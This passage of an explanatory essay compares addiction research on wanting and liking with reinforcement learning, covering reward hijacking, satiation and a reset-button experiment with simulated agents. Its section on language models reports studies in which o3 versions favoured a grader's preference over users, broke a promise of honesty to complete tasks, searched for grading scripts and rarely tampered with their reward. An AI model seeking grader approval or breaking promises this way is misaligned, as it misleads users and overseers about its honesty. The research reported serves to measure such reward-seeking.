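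Timing may also matter. Critics of the theory pointed out that rats given six hours of daily access to cocaine showed no sensitization. Later researchers found it when they waited 30 days after the last dose, which suggests that tolerance had temporarily hidden it. Rats that took cocaine in binges with pauses between them, as many people do, became even more sensitized than rats with long daily access.

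Dopamine could be low most of the time and surge at a cue, so evidence for a deficit does not rule out sensitization. The two accounts differ more about what the user feels. Researchers who describe a dopamine deficit often say it dulls pleasure, so a user with depleted dopamine would enjoy very little, including the drug. But Parkinson's patients, who also have low dopamine, still enjoy sugar and milkshakes, so a dopamine deficit by itself is more likely to cause apathy than loss of pleasure.

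### Is it just a habit?

The psychologist Edwin Guthrie once told a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid smoking. The visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking at that moment. Guthrie was used to lighting a cigarette after eating and had done so without noticing.

Habit theories of addiction hold that, with repetition, drug taking depends less on how much the user values the drug and more on an automatic response to the situation. Control of drug taking also seems to shift toward the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in well-practiced movements. Such a habit could persist long after the drug stopped giving pleasure.

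Many experiments count an action as a habit if an animal keeps doing it after the reward has lost its value. Robinson and Berridge object that sensitized wanting could produce the same persistence. The brain evidence is also ambiguous. When people addicted to cocaine see drug cues, they release dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, a region linked to habits, but those who release more also report stronger craving.

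Habits also seem too easy to interrupt. Guthrie smoked because his attention had wandered, and he could presumably have put the cigarette out as soon as he noticed. Barry Everitt and colleagues therefore proposed that drug habits have a special "Must Do!" quality. Robinson and Berridge reply that this reintroduces motivation, and that the extra motivation then explains the compulsion. Trevor Robbins, another habit theorist, has suggested instead that the feeling of having to act may be a rationalization, and compared drug habits to the tics of Tourette's syndrome. Robinson and Berridge doubt that anyone experiences taking a drug as an involuntary tic.

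A person who pressed a button purely from habit might feel neither pleasure nor craving, and might barely notice pressing it. Some habit theorists instead suggest that not performing the action is distressing. The person would then feel growing tension, followed by relief on pressing the button.

### Compulsion or choice?

Other theorists argue that taking drugs is a choice, even in addiction. People with addictions often resist temptation for a while, they respond to threats and incentives, and they choose when to take the drug. Many people who abuse drugs in their teens or twenties stop by themselves in their thirties or forties. These patterns would be hard to explain if people with addictions had no control over their drug use.

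Robinson and Berridge accept these facts, but they distinguish two meanings of compulsion. Aristotle described a person carried off by the wind, who contributes nothing to the outcome, and they agree that addiction is nothing like that. In what they call motivational compulsion, a person still chooses, but an abnormally strong urge distorts the choice. They compare this to starvation, in which people may dream about food and find it almost impossible to ignore, even though eating remains voluntary.

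A strong urge can also lead to relapse in someone who nearly always resists it. Suppose a former smoker has a 99% chance of resisting each temptation, independently of the others. The chance of resisting 100 in a row is about 37%, and for 300 it is about 5%. This person would look self-controlled on almost any day but would still probably relapse. Poor self-control makes relapse more likely, and Robinson and Berridge have long accepted that drugs can damage the parts of the brain that restrain urges.

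Much of this dispute is about the word "compulsion", since both sides agree that people with addictions can respond to incentives and sometimes resist. They disagree more about whether the urge matches what the person expects to gain. If drug taking were an ordinary choice, people who kept pressing a button would presumably think it worth pressing, and might well be content with the result. Incentive-sensitization theory allows for a user who expects little pleasure and sincerely wants to stop, but still feels a strong urge whenever the button is in sight. The rats that returned to the shock rod show that wanting can separate this completely from liking, but Robinson and Berridge expect that in only a few extreme cases of human addiction. More often, as with the drinkers in the ten-year study, users still enjoy the drug, but their craving has grown more than their enjoyment.

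## Which part of a learning machine corresponds to wanting, and which to liking?

In the ten-year alcohol study, drinkers who developed a disorder came to want alcohol more while they still enjoyed it. A machine that hijacked its own reward might also have both wanting and liking, or only one, or neither. That depends partly on which of its parts function as wanting and liking do in a brain. A reinforcement learner has a reward r, a value estimate V, a prediction error δ and a policy, and nobody designed any of them to be wanting or liking. Researchers have proposed several conflicting ways to match them up. In one, for example, r corresponds to liking, while in another it is the basis of wanting.

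All these proposals compare functions. Even if r does the same job in a program that liking does in a rat, the program may not enjoy anything.

### Reward as pleasure

The simplest proposal is in Tomasik's *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014). He tentatively suggests that r triggers liking when it becomes conscious, that δ corresponds to bursts of dopamine, and that the learner's tendencies to act correspond to wanting.

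Tomasik's main argument is that dopamine and pleasure differ in timing. In a trained animal, dopamine responds to the cue, but most of the pleasure comes from eating the food. In this respect pleasure resembles r, which stays the same whether or not the learner expects the reward, rather than δ, which fades as the learner comes to expect it. He adds that an unexpectedly large reward raises both r and δ, which may explain why people associate dopamine with pleasure.

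He also argues from anatomy. Modelers usually place the brain's value estimates in the ventral striatum, whereas the ventral pallidum contains hedonic hotspots. This argument is weak because the other main hotspot is in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum.

The larger difficulty is that r is also the source of everything a machine learns to value. If r were liking, learned wanting would always derive from liking, and the two could separate only if something acted directly on the learner's tendencies. Amphetamine does seem to act this way in rats, but the standard equations have no term for this effect, so Zhang and colleagues had to add one, κ.

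A second proposal treats liking as the critic and wanting as the actor in a common design called an actor-critic learner. The actor holds the policy and selects actions. The critic estimates value, and its prediction errors signal to the actor which actions turned out better or worse than expected. Campero's (2024) *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* draws this proposal from a 2013 chapter by Richard Holton and Kent Berridge, and includes it among 13 features that researchers have linked to conscious pleasure and pain.

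This division explains how an animal can learn that a food is good without having any urge to eat it now. It also offers a simple description of addiction, in which the actor keeps selecting something that the critic no longer gives a high value estimate. But a critic estimates long-run reward, and Campero himself notes that liking is often tied to immediate sensations, while wanting becomes associated with long-run consequences. The mapping needs nearly the reverse. An ordinary actor also could not keep favoring such actions for long, because every disappointing result would weaken the action that led to it. Something would have to keep driving the actor directly, and the standard design includes nothing that does.

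### Liking as a correction to value

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who models the brain as a reinforcement learner, places wanting close to the critic. In *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, he proposes that the brain attaches a signal called valence to every thought. A thought with positive valence persists and may lead to action, while the brain drops a thought with negative valence and tries another. He considers valence nearly the same as incentive salience.

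In Byrnes's account, valence is a mixture of value and reward. It depends partly on expected outcomes, so the idea of walking to the store for candy can be appealing even if the walk isn't. It also responds directly to events such as pain, or food when one is hungry. Liking is a separate signal from innate circuits that helps set valence and corrects what the brain has learned to expect.

The innate circuits correct the brain's learned guess at the valence of a thought by supplying their own signal. The actual valence is a weighted average of the guess and that signal, with weights that depend on the situation.

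When a thirsty person feels water on the tongue, the innate signal almost entirely determines the valence, whatever the guess was. Byrnes calls this "override mode". The guess then moves toward the signal, so the thought of water is already appealing next time. When the same person is puzzling over a math problem, the innate circuits contribute little, and the valence depends almost entirely on the guess. In this "defer-to-predictor" mode, the brain learns by comparing each guess with the next one, as in temporal-difference learning with the reward r set to zero.

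Most situations fall between these extremes, so wanting and liking can differ. Suppose someone in a cold room thinks of going upstairs for a sweater. The learned guess is +6 because the sweater will help. The innate signal is −2 because climbing the stairs is mildly unpleasant. If the innate signal has a quarter of the weight, the valence is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × (−2) = 4, so the person goes upstairs without enjoying it.

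One reader objected that innate circuits could hardly recognize an email from a close friend or the successful end of a research project, both of which can be very pleasant. Byrnes replied that the circuits are innate but many of their inputs are learned, so they can respond to what a person is thinking about. This is possible, but it makes the theory harder to test, since almost any pleasure could then count as innate. Byrnes was not very confident in this part of his model and gave a 30% chance that he would find it wrong in an important way within a year or two.

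The sweater is also a mild case of wanting without liking, because the person expects to be better off. The rats that kept touching the shock rod are harder to explain. Byrnes's model can explain their behavior if the laser raised the final valence directly, bypassing both the learned guess and the innate signal. By contrast, hijacking the innate signal itself would be pleasant and would also teach the person to want whatever they were thinking about at the time. That fits the animals that returned to places where they had received opioids.

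### Liking as a loan

Dayan (2022) reverses Tomasik's mapping in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*. In his account of food, r is the nutrition that the gut eventually detects, and it is the basis of wanting. Liking is an early guess at r.

An animal needs such a guess because digestion is slow. By the time the gut registers a meal, the animal has done many other things, so it is hard to tell which action led to the nutrition. A sweet taste arrives at once and usually predicts nutrition. Dayan compares liking to a loan. It helps the animal learn quickly, as long as digestion later provides the nutrition that the taste predicted.

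The mathematics comes from a technique called potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues developed in 1999 to speed up reinforcement learning. It adds a term to the prediction error:

δ = r + [φ(next) − φ(now)] + V(next) − V(now)

Here φ is the potential, a hint about how good a situation is. Only changes in φ enter the formula, and Dayan identifies liking with them. He leaves out the discount factor γ for simplicity.

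Suppose a morsel of food is worth 1. When the animal tastes it, φ rises from 0 to 1, so the animal immediately gets a prediction error of +1, which it can learn from. When the gut later detects the nutrition, r is 1 but φ falls back to 0, so the two cancel and the error is 0. If the morsel contained only artificial sweetener, r would be 0 and the fall in φ would produce an error of −1.

Extra rewards can badly distort what a machine learns if they aren't taken back when it undoes its progress. In one simulation, researchers rewarded a program for steering a bicycle toward a goal but didn't penalize it for steering away, and it learned to ride in small circles. With a potential, the program loses exactly as much reward by riding away as it gains by riding back, so it gets no extra reward for circling.

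Dayan simulated three flavors to show what happens when taste and nutrition disagree:

| Flavor | Sweetness (φ) | Nutrition (r) | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutritious but not sweet | 0 | 2 | Values it slowly, but ends up valuing it most |
| Sweet but not nutritious | 2 | 0 | Values it highly at first, then stops valuing it |
| Moderately sweet and nutritious | 1 | 1 | Quickly reaches the right value |

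These are predictions, since Dayan knew of no experiment that had tested these three flavors together. But related experiments support the idea that taste and nutrition have separate effects. Researchers can let an animal lick one liquid while a tube delivers a different one to its stomach. What reaches the stomach strongly affects what the animal later seeks out and how much it consumes, but it has much less effect on how much the animal likes the taste. Sucralose, a sweetener with no nutritional value, triggered as much dopamine release in rodents' ventral striatum as sugar did. This would be expected if a taste can produce a prediction error before digestion starts.

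Timing is a problem for the theory. The potential should stay high until signals arrive from the gut, and the brain would have to remember which food caused them. Animals given nutritious and non-nutritious pellets less than two minutes apart often confuse them. The theory also suggests that a sweet taste without nutrition should lose its pull with experience, yet many people drink diet soda for years. The caffeine may be part of the reason.

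If Dayan is right, liking would be difficult to hijack permanently. Suppose someone held φ at a high level. The prediction error would jump once, when φ rose, and after that φ(next) − φ(now) would be zero. The signal would continue only if φ kept rising.

### What people feel while they learn

These proposals differ on whether pleasure follows the reward itself or some comparison, which can be tested by asking people what they feel as they learn. Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning*, tested whether feelings depend on how large a reward is, on how it compares with what the person expected, or on how it compares with what another choice would have brought.

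In their first study, 101 students repeatedly chose between two abstract images and saw how much money each image would have paid, from a loss of $5 to a gain of $5. On two-thirds of the trials, they rated how good or bad they currently felt. The researchers excluded 22 students for poor data and analyzed 79. In the second study, they recruited 191 adults online and analyzed 120. The payoffs were now either +$2 or −$2, with odds that drifted over time, and participants rated how a particular choice or outcome made them feel.

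All three factors affected people's feelings in both studies, but their importance differed greatly. The table shows the share of the estimated effects that each factor explained.

| Factor | Study 1: "How do you feel now?" | Study 2: "How did this make you feel?" |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the reward | 18% | 71% |
| Prediction error | 50% | 4% |
| Comparison with the option not chosen | 24% | 9% |

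Parr and colleagues had predicted that the more specific question would draw attention to the reward itself. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the wording may not explain the whole change.

These results suggest that a constant reward would feel less good over time but would still give some pleasure. Once a person expected the reward, the prediction error would be zero, so anything it had added to the feeling would be gone. The reward itself would still contribute, and so would the comparison with other options, as long as the person kept noticing that they were worse. The first study suggests that much of the feeling might fade, and the second that very little would. But the percentages describe why ratings varied from trial to trial, and neither study gave anyone the same reward indefinitely. The ratings also measured how pleasant people's emotions were, which is broader than liking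 a taste.

A third study tested whether feelings affect later choices. The researchers recruited 421 students and analyzed data from 323 of them. On each trial, a box on the screen showed a gain or loss of $2, and the student then chose between two shapes. Half the time the student received the amount in the box, whatever they had chosen. The rest of the time they received the outcome of the shape they had chosen, which was a gain of five cents, a loss of five cents or nothing. All the shapes were equally good.

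Students felt worse about a shape's outcome when they had just missed a $2 gain than when they had just escaped a $2 loss. They were also less likely to choose that shape again, though the missed gain or escaped loss had nothing to do with the shape's payoff. Feelings, as well as money, therefore seemed to reinforce choices. If so, what a human brain treats as reward (r) is partly internal, and pleasure contributes to it.

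The students might instead have compared each outcome with the box, and that comparison could have separately caused both the feeling and the later choice. Parr and colleagues reply that a comparison that determines how people feel is part of an emotional response. Their reply depends mostly on how they define an emotional response, and it leaves open whether the *felt* part affects the choice.

### Hijacking a learner at three points

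The proposals matter more because different kinds of hijack have different effects, as a simple example shows. Suppose a machine stays in one situation, with γ at 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, and its value for that situation starts at 0.

The machine might hijack r by writing a fixed number c into the place in memory that holds it. Its value then settles where it equals one more reward plus the discounted value of staying:

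V = c + γV, so V = c/(1 − γ)

If c is 1, the value settles at 10. At that point the prediction error is 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10, or zero, and learning stops.

A hijack might instead fix δ, the prediction error, at 1. The value then rises by 0.1 at every step and never settles, because the machine keeps receiving the signal for "better than expected". Redish's model of addiction works this way once the user has learned to expect the drug's ordinary reward.

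| Steps | Value if r is fixed at 1 | Prediction error if r is fixed at 1 | Value if δ is fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 100 | 6.34 | 0.37 | 10 |
| 500 | 9.93 | 0.01 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 100 |

The two hijacks look almost identical for the first ten steps. By step 1,000, one machine's value is high and stable, while the other's is ten times as high and still climbing.

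The third place to interfere is between value and action. Suppose the can-collecting robot values the kitchen at 5 and the corridor at 4, and chooses between them by a standard rule in which the odds depend on the gap between the values. It picks the corridor about 27% of the time. If a hijack triples the corridor's value only when the robot chooses, the corridor counts as 12 and the robot picks it 99.9% of the time. The effect starts with the next choice and stops as soon as the hijack does. The stored value stays at 4 throughout, so the robot hasn't learned anything false about the corridor.

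This kind of hijack can reverse a preference only if it is selective. If it tripled both values, the robot would choose the kitchen even more reliably, 95% of the time instead of 73%. A robot that always picked the higher value would make the same choice as before. κ is selective because each appetite has its own κ.

Addictive drugs seem to resemble a fixed prediction error or a raised gain more than a fixed reward. Amphetamine acts at once, as a raised gain would, and long-term drug use might also inflate learned values, despite the evidence against Redish's strict floor. A program that overwrites its reward register fixes the reward instead. Its learned value is high but stable, and the equations don't make it want the reward more and more. It is therefore risky to infer from drug addiction that such a program would crave its reward.

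An opioid injection into a hedonic hotspot may be a closer biological parallel, at least if r corresponds to liking. But those injections also made rats eat more, whereas a fixed r does not directly affect how strongly the learner pursues anything else.

Whether the program would *like* its fixed reward depends on which part of it corresponds to liking. On Tomasik's proposal, the liking would continue because the program still receives r at every step. On Dayan's, a constant signal that worked like φ would give one burst and then nothing. On Byrnes's, a constant innate signal would stay pleasant, and the learned guess would rise to match it.

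### Reward as a training signal

A machine may also neither want nor like its reward. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, argued in 2022 that a trained agent won't automatically treat reward as its goal. On his view, reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat them in similar situations.

Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. The robot is probably processing information about the trash when the reward comes, so training strengthens routines such as "if there is trash ahead, grab it". The robot may later learn that the button causes these changes, but it has no particular reason to press it, because nothing has trained the robot to care about being changed. It might even avoid the button, since the resulting changes could make it stop picking up trash.

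Turner made this argument mainly about policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and don't require the agent to predict or even observe its reward. In Berridge's terms, the reward in such a system belongs mostly to learning, the third component. The resulting policy might still contain something like wanting, but directed at getting trash into cans rather than at reward.

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion about agents that plan. He describes such an agent as a planner with desires and a little demon that edits those desires whenever the reward differs from what the planner expected. The demon assigns credit crudely, to whatever the planner happens to be thinking about, which might be food, a friend or, occasionally, the reward signal itself.

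The order in which the agent learns things therefore matters. A child learns early that eating candy predicts a certain reward. Years later, the same person may learn that certain brain signals predict it equally well. By then the candy already accounts for the reward, so there is no prediction error to correct. Because of this blocking effect, known from animal learning, the person understands the brain signals without coming to want them.

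Byrnes allows that an agent may want reward, but he distinguishes a weak drive, in which the agent prefers more reward if other things are equal, from a strong one, in which it cares about nothing else. He thinks almost all people have at most the weak drive, because they also care about other things.

If a robot gets reward only when it picks up trash, training selects for picking up trash just as strongly as for getting reward. This is a reply to the common objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should eventually produce agents that seek it. Another objection is that the answer depends on the algorithm. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on LessWrong, credits the writer Gwern with arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The argument is most convincing for programs that search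 through possible actions and choose the one with the highest predicted reward. But these programs act on learned predictions, which may be wrong about the effects of tampering with the reward until the programs have tried it.

Turner is right that reward doesn't become a goal by definition. Whether it becomes one in practice has to be tested.

### Do language models pursue reward?

Language models are a useful test because they receive reward during reinforcement learning, when an automated grader scores their answers and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, but normally get no score when people later use them. On Tomasik's mapping, a model in use would therefore have nothing that corresponds to liking, though it would still have tendencies to act, which he links to wanting.

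Language models also differ from Turner's trash-collecting robot because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. They can reason from the start about what a grader will score highly, and reinforcement learning can strengthen that reasoning if it leads to higher scores. Turner has acknowledged that he overlooked this in 2022, and he now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did then.

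The best evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by the safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI. When a grader rewards helpfulness, a model that wants to please the grader behaves the same as one that wants to help its user. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader and observed whether the models' behavior changed too.

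To do this, they trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, and in the other copy's documents these preferences were reversed. If both copies write in the style their documents attribute to the grader, they are putting the grader's preference ahead of the user's.

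An earlier version of the method failed because it changed beliefs about only one party. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it read that European law favored a certain style, it concluded that the leadership must want to comply and adopted the style. The new method avoids this problem by setting two parties against each other. The researchers tested it on short coding tasks, using models they had trained to please the grader, users or the leadership, and it correctly identified whom each model was trying to please.

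They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its choices between other parties, such as users and the leadership, changed comparatively little.

In the most striking test, the model had explicitly promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded completing the task and the leadership preferred honesty. When the documents said the reverse, it broke the promise only 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version was therefore much more honest when the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, even though they also said that the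 developers' leadership preferred completing the task.

The 87% was close to the model's rate before it read any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewarded completion changed little, perhaps because the model already behaved as if it did.

Training a model to exploit flaws in its tests also made it more responsive to graders. Beliefs about the grader shifted behavior by an average of 33 percentage points in the unmodified gpt-oss-120b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, and by 86 points in a version trained this way.

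Other evidence suggests that this isn't limited to one method. In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues found that some versions of o3 from the same training run often searched for the grading script and read it. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represented graders internally during training, sometimes without mentioning them in its written reasoning. Suppressing that representation changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward.

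These results show that reinforcement learning can produce models that pursue a grader's approval, but not that the models want the number r itself. Writing code in the style a grader prefers is different from overwriting the score. In a 2024 experiment at Anthropic, a model that had learned milder forms of cheating very rarely tampered with its own reward when it could. Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of o3 without safety training, mostly on coding tasks, and they caution that a model may seek reward in one setting and not in another. Their measure doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding retraining.

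Even a model that pursues approval may not "want" it in Berridge's sense. The models changed their behavior when their beliefs about the grader changed, as an agent pursuing a goal would. Incentive salience can persist against a person's beliefs, as when cocaine users scrabble after white granules they know aren't cocaine. A closer parallel would be a language model that kept trying to please a grader after correctly concluding that there wasn't one.

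## Can a machine's reward be satisfied?

An agent that controls its own reward could rest contentedly only if getting enough reward made it stop pursuing more. Satiation does this in animals, at least with food, water and salt. Most reinforcement learners have nothing like satiation, but designers can add it. A recent experiment gave learners with satiation an action that satisfied all their needs at once.

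### Hunger, fullness and leptin

Hunger strengthens both the pull of food and the pleasure of eating it, and fullness weakens both. Similarly, Berridge writes that water is more pleasant to someone who is thirsty, warmth to someone who is cold, and coolness to someone who is hot. In the κ model, fullness lowers κ, which weakens the pull of food cues.

Fat cells help people feel full by releasing the hormone leptin. A very rare mutation leaves some people without it, and *Long-Term Stabilization Effects of Leptin on Brain Functions in a Leptin-Deficient Patient* lists the results as severe obesity, overeating and difficulty feeling full. Sadaf Farooqi and colleagues scanned two teenagers with this condition while they looked at pictures of food. According to *The Use of Functional MRI to Study Appetite Control in the CNS*, activity around the nucleus accumbens was higher the more the teenagers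 liked the food, whether they had eaten or fasted. After leptin treatment, this was true only when they had fasted. Scientific American reports that they also became pickier eaters.

Farooqi took this as the first link in people between fullness and liking food. But the evidence comes from only two patients, who rated pictures, so their ratings may have reflected wanting as much as liking.

If fullness simply meant that a need had gone away, an agent could find rest by removing its needs. Many psychologists once thought along these lines. In the drive-reduction theory of Clark Hull and others, hunger is an unpleasant state, and food is rewarding because it relieves that state. Berridge describes several findings that helped to turn the field against this theory:

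- Rats would work for the same current that made them eat, as Margules and Olds had found. If reward were relief from hunger, a rewarding current should have stopped a meal and not started one.
- Hungry rats ran to a place where they could drink milk, but walked slowly to a place where the milk went straight into their stomachs.
- Dogs that received a full day's calories through a vein went on eating their usual amount as well, and became obese.

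Berridge concludes that hunger works mainly by making food more attractive and pleasant. The dogs are the most relevant case here, because they kept pursuing food after they had got the calories they needed another way.

### Reward as the reduction of a drive

An ordinary machine reward has no equivalent of fullness. A robot that receives a reward of 1 for each can it collects still receives 1 for the thousandth. Its value estimate eventually stops rising, but the robot isn't sated, because it will still collect another can rather than do anything worth less. Models of animal learning usually lack an equivalent of fullness too. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* notes that the vast majority of reinforcement learning theories leave out how the body's state changes the value of a nutrient.

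Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, fill this gap by reviving Hull's idea in mathematical form. Each bodily variable, such as blood sugar or temperature, has an ideal level called its setpoint. The drive, written D, measures how far the body is from its setpoints, and reward is the amount by which the drive falls:

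r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose an animal is four units short of food, each mouthful supplies one unit, and the drive is the square of the distance from the setpoint. The drive starts at 16. The first mouthful lowers it to 9, for a reward of 7, and each later mouthful earns a smaller reward. The last column of the table includes a bonus of 2 for every mouthful, which I explain below.

| Mouthful | Drive before | Drive after | Reward | Reward with a bonus of 2 |
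|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | −3 | −1 |

Without the bonus, the animal should stop after four mouthfuls, because a fifth would take it past the setpoint. The total reward from those four is 7 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 16, which equals the drive it started with.

It could not have collected more by any other route. Over three steps, the total reward is:

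(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + (D₂ − D₃) = D₀ − D₃

Over any number of steps, each drive value between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Since a drive can't be negative, the total reward can never exceed D₀, the starting drive. If the animal gets hungry again, it can gain more reward by eating, but it has already lost the same amount while its hunger grew.

Discounting does not break this limit. With a discount factor γ, the three-step total becomes:

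D₀ − (1 − γ)D₁ − γ(1 − γ)D₂ − γ²D₃

Every term after D₀ is zero or negative. The formula also shows why Keramati and Gutkin think animals discount. Without discounting, only the first and last drives count, so a route through near-starvation scores as well as a comfortable one. An agent that discounts does best by meeting its needs early and keeping them low.

### How satiation can fail

The bonus in the table stands for something that makes food rewarding regardless of need. Keramati and Gutkin use such a term to model very tasty food, citing evidence that stimulating opioid or dopamine receptors can make animals or people overeat. An animal that receives the bonus eats one mouthful too many. The bonus also removes the limit on total reward, because an animal that kept getting hungry and eating again would gain 2 with every mouthful.

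What an animal finds rewarding can also differ from what it needs because, in Dayan's account, the brain judges food by its taste before the body digests it. Keramati and Gutkin cite a 1969 experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that gave them water by mouth, but not one that sent the same amount directly to their stomachs. The total amount of water they received, by either route, alone determined when they stopped pecking. So the taste of water made pecking rewarding, and the water sated the animals however it reached their stomachs.

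The effect of a hijack could therefore depend on where it acts. If it removed the need, the reward would shrink as in the table. If it only signalled that relief was coming, the need would stay at four units and every dose would bring the same reward of 7, unless the animal learned to distrust the signal. Keramati and Gutkin explain the appeal of saccharin, which has no calories, as an error of this kind.

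Keramati, Durand and colleagues (2017) extend the theory to escalating cocaine use in *Cocaine Addiction as a Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning Disorder*. They propose that cocaine quickly corrects a deviation from the setpoint, but that long use slowly shifts the setpoint itself, so the user would need more of the drug to reach the same satisfaction.

The theory explains why the rats walked slowly toward milk they didn't taste, since they had no taste to signal relief, but it doesn't fit the dogs well, because they should have eaten less once they received calories by vein. Satiation in animals seems to depend on more than the size of a need, so a machine with a homeostatic reward has a simpler and more reliable form of satiation than a dog does.

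### A button that removes every need

A homeostatic reward has a limit, so it might be safe from hijacking, since an agent that had taken all the relief available would have good reason to return to its task. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested this in two small simulated worlds. In DoorKey, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. Finishing quickly earns a task reward of nearly 1.

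The agents also had three needs: to explore, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 in every attempt and grew slightly at each step, up to a maximum of 1. Seeing a new view reduced the need to explore by 0.1, while picking up an object or opening a door removed the corresponding need. The drive was the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. By the argument above, this was also the most an agent could earn from its needs in one attempt.

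Metoyer then turned an action that normally does nothing into a reset button, which set all three needs to zero. An agent that pressed it at the start earned the full 0.75 at once. Suppose the needs then grew by 1/160 per step, and the agent did nothing to relieve them until it pressed the button again 16 steps later. Each need would have grown to 0.1, so the second press would earn 3 × 0.1² = 0.03, which would only offset the 0.03 the agent had lost while the needs grew. If they grew by 1/40 per step, the second press would earn 0.48, again after a loss of 0.48.

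Pressing the button repeatedly is therefore a poor strategy, because an agent that never finishes the task can't earn more than 0.75. The best policy is to use the button and also finish the task. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each world and found that an agent with full knowledge of the layout could always earn at least 1.46 by pressing once or twice and then finishing.

Each agent trained for two million steps using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method that changes the policy a little at a time. Metoyer counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded at least 90% of the time in the last tenth of training. "Rescaling" in the table is a common option that adjusts the learning signal to a standard size within each batch of experience.

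| World | Growth of needs per step | Rescaling | Solved with the button | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Across the four DoorKey settings, agents solved the task in 2 of 80 runs with the button and 71 of 80 without it. Seeing only part of the world at a time cannot explain the failures, because agents with the same limited view usually succeeded without the button.

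The button also made a helpful reward harmful. With rescaling on, agents that received only the task reward solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Adding slowly growing needs raised this to all 20, apparently because the agents were then rewarded for picking up the key and opening the door. Adding the button as well lowered it to 1.

### Neither bliss nor craving

In DoorKey, the agents with the button made choices that were close to random at the end of training. Metoyer measured this by entropy, which is at most 1.946 for a choice among seven actions. The median was between 1.84 and 1.94 with the button, and between 0.07 and 1.14 without it. The agents' behavior in these results doesn't suggest that they found bliss and gave up their work, or that they couldn't stop pressing.

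An agent choosing at random would press the button on about 14% of steps. The trained agents pressed on only 6 to 10% of steps when needs grew slowly, and on 19 to 27% when needs grew quickly. With quick growth and rescaling on, the median was 71% after 200,000 steps of practice, but it later fell to 27%. The agents had evidently learned something about when pressing was worthwhile, and by the end they weren't pressing compulsively. They also stayed active instead of resting. They picked up the key in most attempts and opened the door in about one in six, then usually wandered until time was nearly up.

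Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. A random agent would press about 91 times in 640 steps, which should keep its needs low and earn it most of the 0.75 without any learning. The trained agents earned 93 to 96% of that maximum. To learn that finishing the task is worth much more, an agent needs to earn the reward for finishing, which a nearly random agent rarely does. Frequent small rewards from the button may mask that rare reward.

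The training records fit this account. Half of the DoorKey agents with a button reached the goal at least once within about 27,000 steps, but few learned to do it reliably. Of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only seven had partly learned the task before getting worse. Most of these agents therefore never became competent at the task, rather than mastering it and then abandoning it for the button.

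Charging for the button is another way to distinguish this failure from craving. Metoyer did so in DoorKey, with slow growth and rescaling on:

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

A penalty of 0.1 per press can outweigh the button's benefit, even though the first press earns 0.75. An agent that does the task relieves most of the same needs along the way, so the button adds little. In a simplified version of DoorKey, Metoyer calculated that the button was worth only about 0.012 to an agent following the best policy. Repeated presses are worth little too, because the agent would have to wait about 30 steps for its needs to grow enough to offset the penalty.

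Metoyer had expected agents to keep pressing despite this disincentive and to solve the task in only three of 20 runs. They nearly stopped pressing, which is some evidence against anything like craving, but it isn't decisive because people with addictions also respond to disincentives such as price.

Agents without a button behaved in a way that looked more like compulsion. When needs grew by 1/20 per step in DoorKey, nine of ten agents spent their attempts picking up and dropping the key. This kept one need low while the other two climbed nearly to their maximum. The agents lost more than 1 per attempt, so they kept doing something that served them badly even by the measure they were trained on. But no agent settled into this habit in KeyCorridor, or in DoorKey with rescaling off, so it seems to come from a quirk of the learning method in one setting.

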